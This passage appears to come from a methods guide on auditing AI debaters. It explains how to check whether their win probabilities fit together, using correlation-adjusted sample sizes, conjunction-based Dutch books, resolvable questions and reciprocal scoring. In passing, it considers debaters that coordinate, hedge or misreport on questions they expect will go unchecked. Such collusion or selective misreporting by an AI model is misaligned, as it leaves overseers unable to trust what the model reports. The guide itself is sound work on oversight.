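These figures assume independent contests, but debates on the same motion are likely to have similar gaps. If an audit has m debates on each motion, and the gaps in two debates on the same motion have a correlation of ρ, then n debates are worth only

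n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Prasad and Nguyen held 60 debates on six motions in each condition, so m was 10. If ρ were 0.2, their 60 debates would be worth about 21. More debates on the same six motions could never be worth more than 6 / 0.2 = 30, so they could never reach the required 63. Holding two debates on each of 38 motions would reach it with only 76 debates.

The correlation can't be guessed in advance. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at 0.74 for a small model's results on mathematics problems made from the same template, but only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. A test of 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. A pilot on separate questions predicted a ratio of 3.49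 for this kind of increase, close to the measured 3.52, once the calculation allowed for the limited pool of templates.

Auditors can calculate a margin of error by resampling whole motions instead of single debates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions and their paraphrases, and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. But resampling works poorly with few groups, so it is safer to write more motions. In Qiu's tests, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two software projects.

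The same models also appear in many debates, which matters if the audit concerns AI debaters in general, because ten models are a small sample however many debates they hold. An audit of one particular pair only has to vary the motions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also treats prompts and judges as sources of error, so an auditor should vary those as well.

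Ten models form 45 pairs. If none had a real excess, a 5% test would still flag about two. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison the researcher could report, and an audit of many pairs needs a similar correction.

### Questions that link the two sides

Two debaters who disagree can still pass the complement check if their disagreements cancel out. Suppose both say there is a 50% chance that the judge will accept a key study, and the auditor asks each debater for their chance of winning if the judge accepts it and if the judge does not.

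| | A's chance of winning | B's chance of winning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| If the judge accepts the study | 80% | 50% | 130% |
| If the judge rejects the study | 40% | 30% | 70% |

Each debater is coherent, since 60% is the average of A's two conditional chances and 40% is the average of B's. Their overall chances also fit together, but the debaters disagree by 30 points about what will happen in each case.

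The auditor can turn this disagreement into a Dutch book by asking about conjunctions, events that require two things to happen. A gives 40% to "the judge accepts the study and A wins", while B gives 25% to "the judge accepts the study and B wins". Exactly one of these happens if the judge accepts the study, and neither happens otherwise, so the two probabilities should total 50%, but they total 65%. A bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each conjunction and buys a third of a ticket on acceptance is guaranteed a profit of 0.05.

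Conjunctions also work better than conditional questions when the debaters have private information. If both debaters are calibrated, the probabilities they give to conjunctions must add up correctly on average over all contests, so an auditor can check them without knowing the outcomes. Their conditional probabilities need to add up to 100% on average only over the contests in which the condition comes true, so the auditor must know which contests those are.

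An audit can also check events that overlap. Suppose six judges vote, debater A gives itself a 55% chance of at least four votes, and debater B gives itself a 60% chance of at least two. At least one of these events must happen, and both happen only if A wins four votes to two. The two probabilities add up to 115%, so they imply a 15% chance of that result. If either debater gives it 5%, the three probabilities don't fit together.

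Asking linked questions tends to reveal more of a single model's contradictions. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions about stock returns. Some sets included all the conjunctions that make up one larger event, while others spread the same number of conjunctions across different events. The average arbitrage profit from GPT-OSS-120B's answers was higher on the complete sets, by 0.0010 for questions linking two stocks and 0.0021 for questions linking two days. An auditor should therefore ask about every part of an event, and calculate each debater's incoherence first, so that one debater's self-contradiction doesn't look like a disagreement between the two.

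### Using questions that resolve

Every verdict provides an outcome if the auditor asks who will win, but only some questions about which side is right will have answers that the auditor can check. Those answers show which debater is wrong and can expose errors that both share. The debaters shouldn't be able to tell which questions will be checkable, because a coalition could then report honestly on those and misreport on the rest.

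In *the forecasting proficiency test*, a participant in the Good Judgment Project estimates that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Telling two similar forecasters apart can take far more.

### Scoring questions that don't resolve

For the remaining questions, an auditor can score a forecast against other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into independent teams and paying each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and be accurate, the best way to predict its median is to try to find the true answer.

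That expectation matters because any shared answer can be an equilibrium. In one of Karger and colleagues' examples, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They could agree on zero without doing any work. But if two of them know that the third always works hard, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, they have to work hard too to win.

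The method can still fail if forecasters make too little effort, expect the other team to be biased, or can coordinate with a friend on that team. They may also ignore information they think the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.5%. Fifty copies of one model would offer less protection, because they are likely to miss the same things.

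In a randomised experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten short-term quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on closeness to actual outcomes, another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of proven forecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardised error scale where lower is better, their median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as outcome scoring on this main measure, but slightly worse on a measure that covered the whole range of each person's predictions.

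A second study had two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predict how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, well below the actual figure of almost 379,000. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they hadn't always reported their exact beliefs. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range questions, where a shared error like the low death forecast would be much harder to notice.

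*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which forecasters report one after another and see all earlier reports. After each report, the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the final report takes the place of the outcome. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns money for moving the forecast closer to the final one.

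If the previous forecast is q, a new forecaster reports p, and the market closes at r, the payment is

r log(p / q) + (1 − r) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Suppose a forecaster moves the forecast from 50% to 70%. With natural logarithms, the forecaster gains 0.167 if the market closes at 80% and loses 0.087 if it closes back at 50%. If everyone repeats the same number regardless of what they know, nobody improves the forecast and the payments are zero.

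Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if the final forecaster has seen enough later reports to outweigh any one person's influence. The proof assumes that:

- everyone is rational, indifferent to risk and known to be so
- they share a common prior
- different pieces of evidence lead to different forecasts
- each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, given the true answer
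- everyone's evidence is somewhat informative, but never close to conclusive

If each person's evidence points to the true answer 80% of the time, the bound requires about 21 later reports to keep the expected final forecast within one percentage point of a forecaster's honest belief. Two debaters can't run such a market by themselves, and copies of them that have read the same transcript wouldn't add independent evidence.

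Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments to future work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a related case in which researchers settled a market on scientific replications at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The traders had expected to be paid based on real outcomes, so the case provides little evidence about how people behave when they know that prices will settle the market.

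Reciprocal scoring is the better choice for now because it has experimental support and needs fewer participants. The auditor shouldn't score the debaters against each other, since that would reward them for matching. Instead, the auditor can compare each debater's probabilities with those of an independent panel that has no side and a good record on resolved questions.

### Reading the result

After recording the separate answers, the auditor can show each debater both questions and both answers in one session and ask again (*joint questioning*). If the gap disappears, the debaters may have learned from each other's numbers, or they may simply have changed their answers to match. Scores on questions whose outcomes become known can help distinguish these explanations.

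| Result | What it may mean | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Large average gap | At least one debater overrates its side, or underrates it if the total is too low. | Compare the swapped debates to look for role bias, and use resolved questions to find out who is wrong. |
| Small average gap | Both debaters may be accurate, but they may also be hedging, sharing an error or coordinating. | Check that the margin of error is narrow, then ask linked questions. |
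| Gap that vanishes under joint questioning | The debaters had different information, overlooked the other side's case or adjusted their numbers to match. | Check whether the joint answers are more accurate than the separate ones. |
| Small gap, but poor scores on resolved questions | The debaters' numbers fit together without being accurate. | Don't rely on their unresolved forecasts. Compare them with an independent panel. |
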